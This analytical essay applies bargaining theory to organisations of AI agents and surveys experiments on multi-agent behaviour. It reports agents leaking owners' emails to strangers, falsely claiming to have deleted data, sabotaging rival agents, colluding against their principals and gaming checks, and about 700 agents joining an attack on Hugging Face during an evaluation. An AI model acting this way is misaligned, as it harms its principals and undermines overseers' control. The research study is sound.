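Acting alike is different from carrying out a plan in which each agent has a separate part. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) reports experiments on agents that had not been told to collaborate or that they shared a place to store files. With a shared store, the agents succeeded jointly in 49 of 50 trials in one version and 47 of 50 in the other. With a private store and an otherwise identical interface, they succeeded in none. Removing an ordinary instruction to check the workspace again before submitting cut one model's successes from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50. A firm that closes channels such as a shared file store makes it harder for agents to organise a joint demand, but each copy of a model may still refuse the same task by itself.

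### When acting as a bloc pays

Nash's formula divides gains between two parties. For three or more, economists often use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley derived in 1953 from a list of properties that a reasonable division should have. Imagine that the parties arrive one at a time, in random order, and each receives whatever its arrival adds to the output. A party's Shapley value is its average receipt over all possible orders. If v(S) is what a group S can produce without anyone else, and n is the number of parties, party i gets

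φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of parties in S.

Suppose a coordinator, C, and two workers, A and B, have a finished output worth 1. None can produce anything alone, and the workers can't produce anything without C, even together. They can arrive in six orders, and in each order exactly one arrival completes the work.

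| Order of arrival | Who completes the work if either worker is enough | Who completes the work if it needs both workers |
|---|---|---|
| C, A, B | A | B |
| C, B, A | B | A |
| A, C, B | C | B |
| B, C, A | C | A |
| A, B, C | C | C |
| B, A, C | C | C |

If either worker is enough, each worker completes the work in one of the six orders and gets 1/6, which leaves 2/3 for the coordinator. If the work needs both workers, each of the three parties completes it in two orders and gets 1/3.

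If the workers merge into a bloc that either works as a whole or stays away as a whole, only two parties remain. Each is indispensable to the other, so the bloc gets 1/2 in both cases. The merger therefore raises the combined share of substitutes (workers who could replace each other) from 1/3 to 1/2 and lowers that of complements (workers whom the coordinator needed together) from 2/3 to 1/2.

Horn and Wolinsky (1988), in *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*, found the same pattern in a model of a firm and two groups of workers. Before bargaining starts, the groups choose to form a joint union if they are substitutes in production and separate unions if they are complements.

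Segal (2003), in *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining*, generalised the condition. Two parties gain by merging if the presence of others reduces their complementarity, which is the output they add together minus the sum of what each would add alone. Without the coordinator, A and B produce nothing, so their complementarity is 0. With the coordinator, it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 if either worker is enough, and 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 if the work needs both. A and B therefore gain by merging only when either worker is enough.

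The split is more lopsided for copies of a model. Suppose n copies are available and the coordinator needs only one. A copy adds something only if the coordinator arrives first and that copy second, which has a probability of 1/(n(n + 1)). With 100 copies, each gets about 0.01 per cent of the output, and together they get about 1 per cent, compared with half if they refuse as a bloc.

The bloc's half share depends on the coordinator having no alternative. If another company's model could do the work equally well, the bloc's share would fall to 1/6. The Shapley value also assumes that the bloc can agree to a deal as well as refuse to work. Copies that all decline a task because of a trained objection can stop the work as a bloc would, but they may not be bargaining for a larger share.

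The firm partly decides whether its workers are substitutes or complements. Two coders who can each write the whole payment module are substitutes. They become complements if one writes the customer's page and the other writes the connection to the bank, because the firm then needs both. With human specialists this change can last for years, because the person who designs the page may be unable to learn the other job. A copy of the same model already has the skill and may lack only the notes and context, so sharing notes can make the agents largely interchangeable again.

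### When agreements with several agents do not bind

These divisions don't specify how the parties bargain. Stole and Zwiebel (1996), in *Intra-firm Bargaining under Non-binding Contracts*, modelled the bargaining process when contracts can't commit the firm or its workers to wages and employment. They found that when no party can gain by renegotiating its terms, the firm's profit is a generalised Shapley value. Their assumption of non-binding contracts suits an AI organisation in which the coordinator can rewrite its agents' terms at will.

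In their game, the firm bargains with one worker at a time. If talks with a worker break down, that worker leaves for good, and the firm starts again with all the others. Brügemann, Gautier and Menzio (2015), in *Intra Firm Bargaining and Shapley Values*, showed that this game does not produce Shapley values after all, because workers who bargain earlier get more. If the firm has promised an earlier worker an extra dollar, it has a dollar less to share with the last worker, whose wage falls by 50 cents. The extra dollar costs the firm only 50 cents, so the earlier worker can push for more.

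Suppose the coordinator needs only one of two workers, and the second adds almost nothing to the output. If talks with one worker break down, the coordinator will split the output evenly with the other and keep 1/2, so only the remaining 1/2 is at stake while both workers are present. By the formula in Brügemann and colleagues, the worker who bargains first gets half of that, or 1/4, the other gets a quarter of it, or 1/8, and the coordinator keeps 5/8 of the output. Under the Shapley value, each worker would get 1/6 and the coordinator 2/3.

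A different procedure, called the Rolodex game, restores the result. A worker who rejects the firm's counteroffer goes to the back of the queue, so nobody can keep the advantage of an early place. Every worker then gets their Shapley value. A coordinator that settles terms with its agents in a fixed order could be giving the first ones an advantage only because of their place in the list.

A model by De Fontenay and Gans (2014), which Brügemann and colleagues also discuss, avoids the queue. Each party sends a separate negotiator to every one-to-one negotiation. All the negotiations take place at once, and a negotiator learns about the others only if one breaks down. Under certain assumptions, this also leads to the Shapley value. Brügemann and colleagues find the model unappealing as a description of an employer and its staff, because a firm's negotiators would normally talk to one another.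 The arrangement is easier to imagine in an AI organisation, where a coordinator can start a new instance for each negotiation and keep the conversations separate.

### Why joining a coalition can make its members worse off

The loss that complements suffer by merging is an example of Harsanyi's joint-bargaining paradox. John Harsanyi pointed out in 1977 that a person can do worse bargaining in a coalition than alone, contrary to the usual idea that people join forces to improve their bargaining position. In *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, Chae and Heidhues treat a coalition as a single institutional player whose preferences combine those of its members. They find that forming a coalition is unprofitable in pure bargaining, where nothing happens unless everybody agrees, but can be profitable in other settings.

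*The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) takes up Chae and Heidhues's explanation that two people have two "rights to talk" when they bargain separately but only one as a coalition. Vidal-Puga treats the right to talk as the right to make a proposal. In his earlier model, every coalition was equally likely to have its proposal put to the others, whereas in the new one the probability is proportional to the coalition's number of members.

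He tests the change on a three-person example in which two people can join forces against the third. When information is incomplete, the two expect 109/96 each if they bargain separately. As a coalition, they expect 108/96 each under the older rule and 112/96 under the new one, so the paradox disappears. In a later version with the same title, Vidal-Puga (2012) extends the result to all convex games, in which a party adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one within it. The case in which the coordinator needs both workers is convex. If the workers' bloc counts double, it gets 2/3 instead of 1/2, so they lose nothing by merging.

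If an AI team can reach the firm only through its coordinator, the team has one right to talk, however many agents it contains. If the firm also accepts proposals directly from each agent, the team may keep several such rights. A firm that wants to know whether a team is stronger than its members should therefore check who can send it proposals as well as whom it can replace.

### Attempts at one theory for every level

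In all these models, the economist chooses in advance who counts as a party. Some AI safety researchers want a theory in which that choice matters less, because the same mathematics would describe an agent, its parts and the group it belongs to.

In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit argues that the lack of a theory of agents made up of other agents, such as corporations with departments or states with citizens, is a critical gap in AI safety. To decide whether a group is itself an agent, he uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's test of whether we can usefully predict the group's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. A corporation often passes this test, while a crowd in a shopping centre probably does not.

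Kulveit sets three requirements for the theory. It must use the same type of mathematical object at every level, which rules out a theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract, because a contract isn't an agent. It must be able to describe real situations, including conflict between levels and cases where the larger agent gains agency at its members' expense. It must also represent intentions. He sees promise in active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats roughly everything as a belief, but he doesn't present a finished formalism.

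A reviewer of the post agreed that it matters when we can regard several agents as one, but was not entirely convinced that the hierarchical framing is important. The reviewer offered a toy model, which they called extremely simplistic, where we can ascribe intent to a choice only if some combination of beliefs and goals would make it the single best option. In the model, two agents each choose heads, tails or a fair coin toss. Tossing can be the best choice for an agent that believes the other's move depends on its own, as in a guessing game where predictable players lose. If both toss, each may therefore have an intention, but the pair has none, because a random mixture of results can't be strictly better than the best result in the mixture. In this model, a team may lack a goal even though every member has one.

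Richard Ngo's *Coalitional agency* looks at bargaining inside a single agent. It treats the agent's goals as subagents that look after their own interests and are aware of their situation. The agent also has a higher-level goal of making its goals more systematic, and this goal bargains with the others. Outside incentives affect each subagent's bargaining position but do not dominate the agent's conduct. Ngo thinks the same dynamics appear in companies and countries, and gives the example of the United States, which began as a coalition of states and still balances their rights against central power.

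Ngo himself raises several objections. Researchers still argue about whether whole AI systems are aware of their situation, so ascribing awareness to their parts is more speculative, and less plausible the smaller the parts are. Training may also change an AI system's goals without giving those goals a chance to bargain. Ngo replies that AI systems may come to influence their own training, for instance by choosing the data or persuading the people in charge.

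His hardest objection is that, without an outside authority, it is unclear what would make an agreement between subagents binding, especially once keeping it goes against the interests of a later version of the agent. He suggests an argument from symmetry, that an agent that breaks its past self's commitments can expect its future self to break the ones it makes now, so keeping commitments may be a natural point of agreement. This is more convincing for one agent over time than for an AI organisation. A coder instance that ends tonight has no future self to worry about unless its copies count as the same agent, and the argument gives no way to decide whether they do.

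One reader also complained that the post's only explanation for why coalitions form is that they avoid the problems of other designs, and that it lacks a model of what a goal is. A more sympathetic reader cited the Persian and Roman empires, which were known for being lenient towards the customs of communities that joined them, but added that this applied to those who surrendered. The example supports coalitions, but it also shows that members can accept a coalition's terms under threat.

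In a later note, Ngo credits the researcher Scott Garrabrant with pointing out that Ngo had combined two ideas. One is that a large agent owes something to the agents already within it. The other is that large agents grow from the bottom up, by merging smaller ones, rather than from the top down, by creating new subagents. AI organisations mostly grow from the top down. The coordinator starts the instances it needs, so they had no independent position to bargain from before they joined.

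*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) takes a more formal approach, representing each agent by a probability distribution and each group by a combination of its members' distributions. The rule for combining them raises each member's probabilities to a power that reflects the member's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the product so that it adds up to 1. The group is then the same type of object as its members, as Kulveit requires. A member benefits from joining if its expected welfare is at least as high under the group's distribution as under its own. This condition indicates whether a member should want to belong, but predicting how hard it could bargain would also require knowing what the others would do if it left.

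### Comparing AI organisations with individual agents

The most direct evidence on how the level of aggregation affects conduct comes from Shen and colleagues, who gave the same tasks to single agents and to organisations built from the same model. Ten tasks, each based on an enforcement action by a different US federal agency, asked for a consultancy proposal. One asked how a regional bank could increase its market presence and profit margins, a problem that Countrywide Financial had solved through discriminatory lending.

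The other two tasks required software. One called for a system that recommended news articles, where false stories tended to attract more views. The other called for a policy for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. For the software tasks, the researchers measured business success by views or cost, and ethical conduct by the share of false articles recommended or sepsis cases missed. For the proposals, a language model graded business value against a consulting competition's rubric and ethics against principles adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models.

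With Claude Opus 4.1, organisations scored higher than single agents on business goals and lower on ethics, on average. Refusals, which get a perfect ethics score and were more common among single agents, explain only part of the ethics gap in the consultancy results. When the researchers removed them, the gap fell from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Human raters who judged 74 proposals also found those from organisations less ethical, giving them an average of 0.38, against 0.72 for those from single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

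The gap changed with a newer model, though not in every task. The table shows Shen and colleagues' regression estimates of how far organisations scored above or below single agents on the same 0-to-1 scale.

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |
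| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |

In the news task, Opus 4.5 raised the ethics scores of single agents and organisations by the same amount, so the gap between them did not change. A firm that tested only single agents would have seen the improvement but not the gap.

Among the other models, Claude Sonnet 4 showed similarly large gaps, GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics in both arrangements, and GPT-5-mini struggled to follow organisational instructions such as the email format. When the researchers graded OpenAI's models against OpenAI's published specification, they found differences in only some scenarios. Across 90 sampled consultancies with 3 to 16 agents, the gap did not depend strongly on whether the structure was hierarchical or flat.

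The study is limited to two kinds of work, and its human raters were crowdworkers without training in ethics. The newest model it includes is Opus 4.5, whereas Beaumaster and Schrater have already tested Opus 5.5. The study measures how far an agent's conduct departs from a developer's specification, so an agent could score badly while doing what its role in the organisation required.

The results show that the agents' conduct changed with scale, but they do not show bargaining. Shen and colleagues chose to study agents that worked towards a common goal and excluded systems in which agents compete for resources. They reported no agent withholding work to get better terms. In one run of the news task, an agent asked a colleague to approve a strategy that maximised misinformation. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm itself and could have withheld approval, but it approved the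 strategy without mentioning the conflict.

The study also gives reason to doubt that all copies of a model will refuse a task together. The agents in each consultancy ran on the same model but had different instructions and information. Those with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow ones, such as financial projections or web searches, kept working. Dividing a task can therefore lead some copies to do parts of it even if all of them would have refused the whole. A researcher could test whether the objecting agents would bargain by giving them something to gain, such as a share of a computing budget, and varying how easily the other agents could complete the task without them.

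## Evidence on whether agents keep their roles

Experiments are more useful when they give an agent a reason to abandon its role, such as a reward for skipping a check, an order from someone without authority, or a colleague who offers a deal. Without such a reason, we learn little from seeing the agent keep its role. None of the agents discussed below were instructed to threaten anyone, so their behaviour is closer to what a firm would see in ordinary use than behaviour in experiments designed to produce threats.

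### Costly checks that benefit a teammate

A careful review uses the reviewer's computing time, but most of the benefit goes to the coder and the firm. If nobody can see how carefully the reviewer read the code, the reviewer may do better by skimming. The economist Bengt Holmström analysed this problem, moral hazard in teams, in 1982. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) turns this problem into a text game for language models.

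In the two-agent version, each agent must pick an option for its own case. Each option has a visible value, but one is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. Each agent can either answer its own question for a reward of 0.35, or give up that reward and pay a fee to learn which of its teammate's options is unsafe. An agent that pays can then post an anonymous warning. The team succeeds only if both agents pick their best safe option.

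To isolate the effect of incentives, Malenfant replaced the teammate with a script that always did its part, so the team's success depended only on whether the tested model paid. Success was worth 1 to the pair, and the model received a share α of it. With a fee of k, the model gained α − 0.35 − k by paying, so a model maximising only its own reward would pay if α was greater than 0.35 + k. At a fee of 0.10 and a share of 0.40, for example, the model lost 0.05 by paying, although the pair gained 0.55.

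Three models came close to this prediction. The table shows how often they paid when paying led to a small loss, no change or a small gain. Each cell covers 405 decisions.

| Model | Loses 0.05 by paying | Breaks even | Gains 0.05 by paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |

Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Fable 5 paid more than half the time at every setting. Fable 5 paid in 97.9 per cent of the decisions where paying left it worse off, even though it scored perfectly when Malenfant tested it on the payoffs. In its written reasoning, it sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping its teammate from an unsafe choice. Opus 4.8 paid in 46.3 per cent of all the decisions where paying left it worse off, far more than the 14.8 per cent in the table, so it must have helped more often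 in some cases where the loss was larger, which self-interest alone can't explain.

The models behaved differently when both agents were free to choose. Under the game's standard rewards, once the fee exceeds 0.15, each agent does better by keeping its own reward, whatever the other does, but the pair still gains from both paying until the fee reaches 0.30. Self-interest therefore predicts that agents will stop paying above 0.15, yet at 0.30 GPT-5.6 Sol still paid in 70 per cent of decisions and Opus 4.8 in 45.6 per cent. Fable 5, which had often paid when its partner was a script, paid only 5.6 per cent of the time at a fee of 0.15, and its teams did not succeed at any fee. One possible reason is that the script guaranteed success to a model that paid, whereas a free partner might not pay. A firm that tested a reviewer in only one of these settings could badly misjudge its behaviour in the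 other.

Malenfant also let models rewrite their own instructions to raise their scores. Muse's team success rose from 22.2 to 100 per cent, while its rate of paying for information fell from 51.1 to 0.3 per cent. In the game, the option with the highest visible value was always unsafe, and the rewritten instructions relied on this pattern. Success fell to 12.5 per cent when Malenfant removed the pattern and to zero when he reversed it. The equivalent in the payment team is a reviewer that approves everything from a coder who rarely makes mistakes. The firm would not notice the problem until it changed the coder. A different training method, which credited agents for information that changed a teammate's decision, kept the checks in place.

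The game allowed a model either to do the check or to skip it and keep its own reward, so skipping it broke no rule. It would have been shirking only if the model's role had required the check. The prompts also stated the payoffs, whereas a reviewer in a real firm may have no private reward. The experiment is therefore good evidence that some models respond to private incentives when they have them, but weaker evidence of how often reviewers shirk.

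### Assigned and self-chosen roles

Agents have more time to drift from their instructions in standing roles than in a single game. *MiniCorp* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online shop run by AI agents with different responsibilities and access to different information. The agents keep their roles from one decision cycle to the next, while simulated customers, suppliers and competitors react to the firm's actions. Success depends on how well the firm does in this market over time.

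The agents coordinated across roles and adapted their decisions to the market. With explicit long-term guidance, they also kept experimenting with advertising despite weak early returns. These findings concern the firm's decisions and don't establish whether each agent kept to its role, since agents could coordinate well even if some exceeded their permissions. However, the simulator records the agents' messages and decisions and can replay a situation from a saved point, so a researcher could rerun a disagreement after making the marketing agent cheaper to replace, and compare its demands across the two runs.

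Agents can also choose their own specialisms. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares two ways of searching 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. In one, 45 agents had identical prompts and a shared forum, and reviewed one another's findings. They built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of search. In the other, each agent worked alone on a section of code that the researchers assigned to it.

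With Claude Mythos Preview, the self-organised agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), or about ten per million tokens. The assigned agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about three per million. But roughly half of the 266 were outside the directories that the assigned agents had to search, and within those directories the two methods seemed comparable. Much of the advantage may therefore have come from freedom to search easier places. The two methods also differed in their forum and peer review, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of letting agents choose their own roles. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, which is a reason for a firm to use both methods.

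A second Anthropic experiment varied the agents' roles. Groups of agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. One prompt told them to form teams, another specified which teams to form, and a third named one agent as chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. The prompt made little difference, and all the games were bad. How well the agents worked together depended much more on the model. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their code accepted into the shared project, but mainly by avoiding one another's files, while Sonnet 5 also shared its work. Anthropic averaged these measures over the three prompts, so the results don't show whether the agents obeyed their chief executive.

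Agents that are copies of one model may pick the same roles when they choose for themselves. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer (a program that simulates light to draw images) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects also ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another. A firm that wants a coder and a reviewer may end up with two coders if it lets the agents choose.

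### Obeying the wrong person

An agent can also depart from its role by being too obedient. A reviewer that follows a hurried coordinator's order to approve faulty code is not doing the job the firm gave it.

Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* describes a study in which researchers cast pairs of language models as people of different rank, such as principals and teachers or managers and employees. They generated hundreds of conversations of 10 to 15 exchanges with each of six models, including versions of ChatGPT and Llama. The lower-ranking agents were easier to persuade and more likely to comply with harmful requests. Anvesh Rao Vijjini, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, thinks the models copy the dynamics of the human conversations in their training data.

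Some of the effects were subtle, and some of the "harmful" requests were as mild as asking for a dirty joke. The agents had no reward to protect in these conversations, so the study is about deference in speech. Even so, the study suggests a problem with placing a reviewer below the coordinator whose work it must question. The firm could describe the reviewer as the coordinator's peer and see whether it rejects more faulty modules.

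Agents may also obey people outside the reporting line. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave AI agents their own email accounts, lasting memory and control of a computer. Each agent had an owner with authority over it. Over two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. Four of the main agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

The agents carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners, as long as the requests didn't look openly harmful. One researcher claimed to be short of time and asked an agent, Ash, for a list of recent emails. Ash gave him 124 records, most of which had nothing to do with him, and later the full text of nine messages. Another agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number but disclosed it when the researcher asked for the whole email that contained it.

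In another case, a researcher who did not own Ash asked it to keep a password secret and then to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its email program after the researcher had approved the plan twice. The reset left Ash's owner unable to use the program, so Ash had put the researcher's request ahead of its owner's interests. Ash reported that it had deleted the secret, but the email was still on the provider's server.

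The agents did refuse some requests. Doug, one of the Claude agents, became suspicious when a stranger asked it to arrange a meeting with its owner, though it revealed the owner's private email address in the process. Shapira and colleagues also found that the agents were free to act on their own initiative but rarely did, and usually asked people for detailed instructions.

These case studies come from researchers who were looking for failures, so they don't show how often such failures happen. The researchers also gave the agents unrestricted control of their machines and let strangers contact them, against the security advice for the software. With tighter permissions, Ash could not have sent the emails even if it had tried. The cases do show that an agent with no apparent aim of its own can breach its role by misjudging who has authority over it.

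### Deals between competing agents

Agents are more likely to bargain when they need something that another agent has. *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) had five coding agents compete for one computer. Each had to rebuild a program within a private deadline, usually 25 minutes, and could make progress only by running that program on the shared machine. Each agent received 1,000 credits to bid for time. The agents could send one another private messages before voting on the order in which they would use the machine.

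The instructions made bids the main basis for allocation, and nearly all the discussion involved price. The newer and larger models also introduced their own arrangements. The table shows the share of negotiation rounds in which automated judges found each kind of behaviour.

| Behaviour | Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading a favour now for one later | 19% | 13% | 18% | 21% |
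| Forming a coalition | 14% | 10% | 27% | 16% |
| Keeping to a coalition despite a better option | 11% | 1% | 6% | 9% |
| Acting to protect a reputation | 30% | 10% | 6% | 1% |
| Favouring an ally over an equal rival | 2% | 3% | None found | 6% |
| Reopening a settled order | 21% | 8% | 10% | 10% |

Four other models, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, showed almost none of this. They mainly used simple scheduling rules, such as letting the shortest job go first.

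Reopening the order was usually permitted negotiation, since agents did it when unexpected information emerged. Coalitions are harder to reconcile with the agents' roles. In one kind, two agents agreed to take turns at the front of the queue, which Kumar and colleagues compare to bid rotation, a form of collusion in auctions. An agent that honours such a deal may give up time that its own task needs. One agent defended its choice by writing that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". Its principal had not authorised the commitment but bore the consequences.

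These relationships depended on memory. When the researchers limited GLM-5.3's memory to a single round of negotiation, its favours, coalitions and concern for reputation disappeared, as the theory of reputation predicts. The relationships also sometimes broke down into bidding wars late in a run, perhaps because the agents had few future dealings left to protect. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the reports agents wrote after each task may also have encouraged them to drop any strategy that had not completed the task.

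In one test with GLM-5.3, extra resources gave an agent only a temporary advantage. The agent started with 500 more credits than its rivals. It won first place in 45 per cent of rounds while it had more than two-thirds of its budget left, but in only 11 per cent once it had less than a third. An even split among the five agents would have given each 20 per cent. The advantage lasted for some other models.

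SCARCE comes closer to bargaining over terms than Malenfant's game does, but none of its 21 behaviour categories covers threats, so it can't show how common they are. Divide-and-conquer tactics, such as telling two rivals inconsistent stories, appeared in less than 1 per cent of GLM-5.2's rounds and in no other model's. The researchers leave open whether agents would punish those who break a deal, and whether the deals improve or harm the group's results. Language models classified the behaviour, so the exact percentages may depend on how those models applied terms such as "coalition".

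### When the assignments themselves conflict

A firm may cause a breach by giving its agents incompatible tasks. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They stopped one another's programs, disabled accounts and disguised their own software.

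These conflicts ended differently depending on the model. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. In many of the peaceful episodes, the agents cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and asked a person to decide.

Each agent was pursuing exactly the task it had received, and the breach was in how it treated the others. The opposite happened in several Mythos 5 episodes, where the agents settled the dispute with a performance contest between the three languages. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the losing agents abandoned their users' instructions. A human programmer in that position might well suggest a contest, but would normally ask the client before accepting the result.

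The agents had conflicting aims, could obstruct one another, and in some cases reached a settlement, so they had most of what they needed to bargain through threats. In the episodes Anthropic describes, agents sabotaged one another and then made truces, but none explicitly made a demand backed by a threat. The prospect of further sabotage may still have encouraged the truces. Because the researchers designed the conflict to have no solution that satisfied all three users, the results don't show how often agents would fight over ordinary tasks.

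### A joint departure from assigned tasks

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cyber-security evaluation in which each agent should have worked alone. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents that joined recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but this is not evidence of bargaining over terms, because they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored their work.

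Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. They may have learned to cooperate in training. METR reports that, according to a researcher, OpenAI's agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might have led them to treat requests from unknown agents as instructions. METR did not investigate this. A forum post, *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, proposes more specifically that if training rewards a group's results, an agent can learn to give up some of its own reward whenever the group gains more.

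Another post, *Liquid intelligence*, questions this explanation. In a small test of a public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a common pot, GPT-5.6 Sol was only slightly more willing to cooperate with copies of itself than the older GPT-4.1-nano. However, METR estimates that only about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 95 per cent were an internal research model, which may have been trained differently. Malenfant's results for GPT-5.6 Sol are also mixed, since it never accepted the small loss to help the script but often paid when both agents were free to choose.

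According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the agents that discovered the shared channel were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have needed little persuasion from other agents. Researchers could measure other agents' influence by sending the same messages to agents that had shown no interest in cheating.

### Complaints about work

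Agents sometimes express views that sound like the start of a labour dispute. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, by Alex Imas, Andy Hall and Jeremy Nguyen, describes an experiment that Fortune (2026) reported in March. The researchers told each agent it was "Worker C" in a team of four and asked it to summarise a technical document. Half the agents got clear feedback and quick acceptance. A manager made the other half revise adequate work five or six times without explaining what was wrong. The researchers also varied the pay, the manager's tone, and whether low performers might be replaced. Afterwards, each agent completed a survey of its political attitudes.

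In 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, the agents that had done repetitive work expressed less faith in the legitimacy of the system. The shift was about 2 to 5 per cent on a seven-point scale. Only Sonnet 4.5 also became noticeably more supportive of labour unions. Pay and the manager's treatment of the agents made no big difference.

In a smaller follow-up, agents wrote notes for later instances of themselves. The later agents had easy work, but those that read notes from agents with repetitive work still expressed more critical attitudes on average. The notes mostly described working conditions and rarely mentioned politics, so a firm that searched its agents' memory files for political language would probably miss the effect.

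The experiment measured what agents said, not whether they worked less, made demands or refused the next task. The researchers plan to study shirking and sabotage later. They suggest that the agents adopt the persona of people who do the kind of work they were given, and note that in some of the text the agents showed awareness of being in a study. An agent can write in favour of unions and still complete every revision. To test whether the attitude affects conduct, a researcher could give both groups the same second task, allow them to decline it, and compare the quality of their work and the number of refusals.

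### What kinds of departure these are

Sorting the findings by likely cause helps a firm choose a response. A strategic departure here means that an agent leaves its role to pursue an outcome, whether for itself or for a group.

| Kind of departure | Clearest example | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Ash reported that it had deleted a secret when the email remained | It may have stopped looking for a better solution too early |
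| Shirking | GPT-5.6 Sol declined to pay for a teammate's safety when it would lose by paying | The rules of the game allowed this |
| Excessive deference | Agents disclosed emails to people who were not their owners | The researchers gave strangers direct access to the agents |
| Strategic departure | Agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the evaluation scored them | Some may have joined mainly because others asked |

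The evidence for excessive deference comes from two quite different settings, the conversations between ranks and the two-week trial with real email accounts. Both used older models than SCARCE did, and newer models may judge authority better. The evidence for shirking is more precise but comes from one artificial game, in which some models also gave up reward to help others.

The Hugging Face incident shows how strategic departure from a role can overlap with excessive deference. METR found that agents joined both because they thought the research would be useful, which was a strategic reason, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers, which was closer to excessive deference. Stricter rules about whose requests count would do more to stop agents who joined to help their peers than those who joined because they thought the research would be useful.

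Complaints about repetitive work don't fit any of the four categories unless someone links them to the agents' conduct. The side deals in SCARCE and the contest between programming languages are strategic departures in which agents negotiated with one another, against their principals' interests. No agent in these cases withheld its assigned work until its principal offered better terms. This is only weak evidence that agents won't do so, because most of the experiments gave them nothing to demand from a principal and no way to make demands.

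## Evidence on whether agents use threats, and whether threats work

An experiment on threats has to give one agent something to demand and a way to hurt whoever refuses. Researchers can instruct the agent to threaten, which shows whether threats work but not how often agents would choose to make them. They can also leave the choice to the agent and count its threats. So far, agents told to threaten have gained rather little from it, while some agents without such instructions have threatened often.

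### Threats against a reviewer

In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) told one agent, the influencer, to change the behaviour of another, the target. In three of their five settings, the target was a reviewer with good grounds to reject the influencer's request. In a data-protection review, an operations agent asked for approval of a software feature that broke the firm's privacy policy. In a code review, a coder submitted a program with a flaw that the standard tests missed. In a methodology review, an agent submitted a scientific report that left out an analysis the study's published plan required.

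The fourth setting was a negotiation over a meeting time. In the fifth, two research agents shared a forum, and one tried to draw the other away from its line of research. The agent doing the persuading had no way to penalise the other, so this setting tested only persuasion. Persuasion increased by 21.4 percentage points the share of runs in which the other agent changed direction.

In the reviews' baseline runs, the influencer presented its request and accepted the decision. In the other runs, the researchers told it to win approval through persuasion, deception or coercive threats. In the coercion runs, they also gave it tools that could do damage. In the data-protection review, for example, it could file a complaint about slow work in the reviewer's performance record, or report a named project lead to human resources. The reviewer received an alert after each complaint or report, so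 an influencer could file one complaint and credibly threaten to file another. The tools' descriptions did not present them as means of pressure, so the influencer had to discover how they could hurt someone.

Smith and colleagues estimated the effect of each instruction in two ways. The table shows the change in the reviewers' approval rate, in percentage points, averaged over the three reviews.

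| Instruction | Effect of assigning the instruction | Effect among actual attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | +31.2 | +35.5 |
| Persuasion | +18.9 | +17.7 |
| Coercion | +5.7 | +15.0 |

The effect of assignment compares all conversations in which the influencer received the instruction, whether or not it obeyed, with all baseline conversations. The effect among attempts excludes conversations in which the influencer refused or broke another rule, such as by changing the request. The two figures differ widely for coercion, largely because Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the instruction 95 per cent of the time.

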